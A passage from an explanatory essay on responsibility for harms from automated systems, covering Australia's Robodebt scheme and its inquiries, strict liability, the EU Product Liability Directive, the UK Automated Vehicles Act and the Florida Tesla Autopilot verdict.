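Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people claim benefits because their income has changed. Before Robodebt, staff generally treated a mismatch with the tax records as a reason to investigate. Under the scheme, people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they couldn't, the scheme could use the average to decide what they owed.

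A Federal Court judgment of June 2021 put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, which the government had claimed from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026) reports that Centrelink took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, in 2017. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* notes that people have linked the scheme to a number of suicides.

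In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way didn't fit the law, but the proposal ministers approved in 2015 didn't mention this. The Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC): five officials and Scott Morrison, the former prime minister, who had been social services minister when the scheme began, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

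The NACC first declined to investigate six people over the scheme. It said that the Royal Commission had fully explored their conduct and that it could not impose sanctions itself, Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. It reversed that decision and began an investigation in April 2025. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the 2015 proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme. The NACC cleared the other four. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to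 shortcomings in the departments.

Neither official will face prosecution as a result. The NACC concluded that the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because key admissions made during its investigation can't be used in a criminal trial. The NACC can make witnesses answer even if they incriminate themselves, but prosecutors generally can't then use those answers against them. This helped the public learn more about what the officials had done but made it harder to punish them. A separate inquiry by the Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Only those still working in the public service could be fined or demoted.

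Robodebt had the problem of many hands, since it involved two departments, their lawyers, ministers and outside consultants. It didn't have the responsibility gap Matthias describes, because people knew or could have known what the calculation would do. The Ombudsman had also asked questions, as an accountability forum should, and received a misleading answer. An interpretable model would not have changed any of this, because anyone could already have checked the calculation with a calculator.

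### Liability without blame

A court can order someone to pay compensation without finding anyone at fault. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim usually has to prove that the defendant was careless. Under strict liability, the victim only has to prove that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm in a way the law covers, even if the defendant took every reasonable precaution. Cooper and colleagues support strict liability for a range of harms to which many people contributed. They argue that it would shift the "bad luck" from victims to those best placed to prevent the harm.

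Strict liability can also make prevention worthwhile for a company. Suppose a company's software injures ten people a year, at a cost of $100,000 each, and a $600,000-a-year safety programme would prevent seven of the injuries. Any carelessness is hard to prove, so only one victim in five wins under negligence law. If damages equal the cost of the injury, the programme would save the company an average of $140,000 a year under negligence law, which is less than the programme costs. Under strict liability, the company would have to compensate every victim, so the programme would save it $700,000 a year.

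| | Expected yearly cost without the programme | Expected yearly cost with the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $200,000 | $660,000 |
| Strict liability | $1,000,000 | $900,000 |

Only strict liability gives the company a financial reason to pay for the programme. The calculation assumes that every victim sues successfully. If most don't know that software injured them, or can't afford a lawyer, the incentive will be much weaker.

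### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, whether or not they were at fault. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

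A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. This largely removes the excuse available to the manufacturer of Matthias's lift, at least if somebody is hurt rather than an executive missing a meeting. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the bill, which makes many hands less of an obstacle.

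The Directive also deals with opacity. Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump and a patient collapses after an overdose. Her claim could go as follows:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the pump's readings and a doctor's report.
2. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, including logs and test results, though it must protect trade secrets and ask for no more than is necessary.
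3. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the pump was defective.
4. If it does comply but the technology is so complex that she would still have excessive difficulty proving her case, she has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes whichever she couldn't prove.
5. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works or why its design makes her case hard to prove. The manufacturer therefore bears more of the cost of building something nobody can understand, and has a reason to keep good records. But the patient could win without anyone discovering why the pump gave her too much insulin.

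The Directive doesn't impose completely strict liability. A manufacturer can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A single error also doesn't prove a defect. If a scanning tool catches 92 of every 100 cancers, more than comparable tools do, a court might decide that a patient whose cancer it missed was not entitled to expect better.

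The Directive's biggest limitation for high-stakes decisions is that it covers only some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. Purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy are not grounds for a claim by themselves, so a person wrongly refused a loan, job or benefit generally can't use the Directive. She might claim compensation under the GDPR instead, but she would have to show that someone had broken that law and that this had harmed her.

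A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of these people. It was meant for fault-based claims, including discrimination by a recruitment tool. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims of wrongful decisions still depend on each country's ordinary rules.

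### One responsible company, or a jury

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for how a self-driving car drives before the car can be authorised for use on the road. This "authorised self-driving entity" is usually the manufacturer or software developer, and it must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives.

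A 2018 law makes the insurer pay people injured by a car that is driving itself, so victims don't have to investigate the software. The insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Beyond compensation, the 2024 Act requires the company to give the regulator safety information. The company and its senior managers can be guilty of a crime if they withhold information or give false information. Independent inspectors will investigate incidents to learn how to prevent them, without assigning blame. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

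The Act divides responsibility clearly because either the car or the person is driving. Responsibility is harder to assign with driver-assistance software, which steers and brakes while a person is supposed to keep watching. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot software on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

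Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was looking away and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 percent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It assessed the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

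The jury held both the distracted driver and the company responsible for the crash, because the company had sold him a flawed system without adequate warnings. Many supposed responsibility gaps may turn out to be shared responsibility once a court has heard the evidence, though the percentages a jury assigns aren't necessarily right.

### Could strict liability cost lives?

Making companies pay for every injury could keep a safer system off the market. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year, a driverless fleet replacing them would injure 40, and each injury costs $100,000. The fleet would save the city $6 million a year, but its owner would have to pay $4 million for the remaining injuries and would receive nothing for preventing the other 60. If the owner kept the fleet out of the city for this reason, 60 more people would be injured every year.

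The market might solve the problem in this example. Drivers already pay for the injuries they cause, mostly through insurance, so a fleet with $4 million in claims should be able to undercut drivers with $10 million. The problem is harder to solve for a diagnostic program, because its developer may earn a few dollars per scan while most of the benefit goes to patients. If the developer were strictly liable for every missed tumour but a doctor were liable only for negligence, a hospital might find it cheaper to keep a doctor who missed more tumours.

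The EU's rules reduce this danger because liability requires a defect, not just a mistake. But nobody yet knows how accurate courts will expect a diagnostic program to be, and that uncertainty could lead a cautious developer to delay release. The harm from such delays is hard to measure because nobody can count the patients an unreleased program would have saved. A legislature could limit the delays by capping damages or paying victims from a common fund, but either would weaken the incentive to make a system safer.

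### What payment leaves out

Berber and Srećković (2023), in *When something goes wrong*, reject no-fault compensation, which pays victims without anyone having to establish fault, as a full solution because it leaves too much room for abuse. A company could treat the payments as a running cost and carry on. If a faulty model saves a lender $5 million a year and its victims receive $1 million, the lender has little financial reason to replace it.

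The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* argues that attending only to who must pay compensation leaves out other valuable parts of responsibility. Cranefield and Oren list compensation as one of four remedies that people expect when a public service fails them. People also expect the service to correct the error, sanction those responsible, and change its practices so that the failure doesn't happen again.

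Payment can still matter more to a victim than an explanation. A courier who lost three months' income because of a false fraud alert may need the rent money first. A lawsuit can produce an explanation as well as money, because it forces a company to disclose documents and its staff to testify. But most lawsuits settle, often on confidential terms. Before the Florida trial, Tesla rejected a proposal to settle for $60 million. If it had accepted, the victims would have been paid sooner, possibly by years, but no jury would have decided whether Autopilot was defective.

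In November 2020 the government settled the Robodebt victims' class action without admitting liability. It agreed to repay what it had collected, cancel the remaining debts and pay a further A$112 million in compensation. That would have been about A$260 each before legal costs if divided equally among 433,000 people. The settlement didn't explain how the scheme had continued for so long. The judge who approved it thought incompetence was a more likely explanation than conspiracy.

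The Royal Commission later uncovered evidence that officials had known about the legal problem. The victims' lawyers used this evidence to challenge the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.
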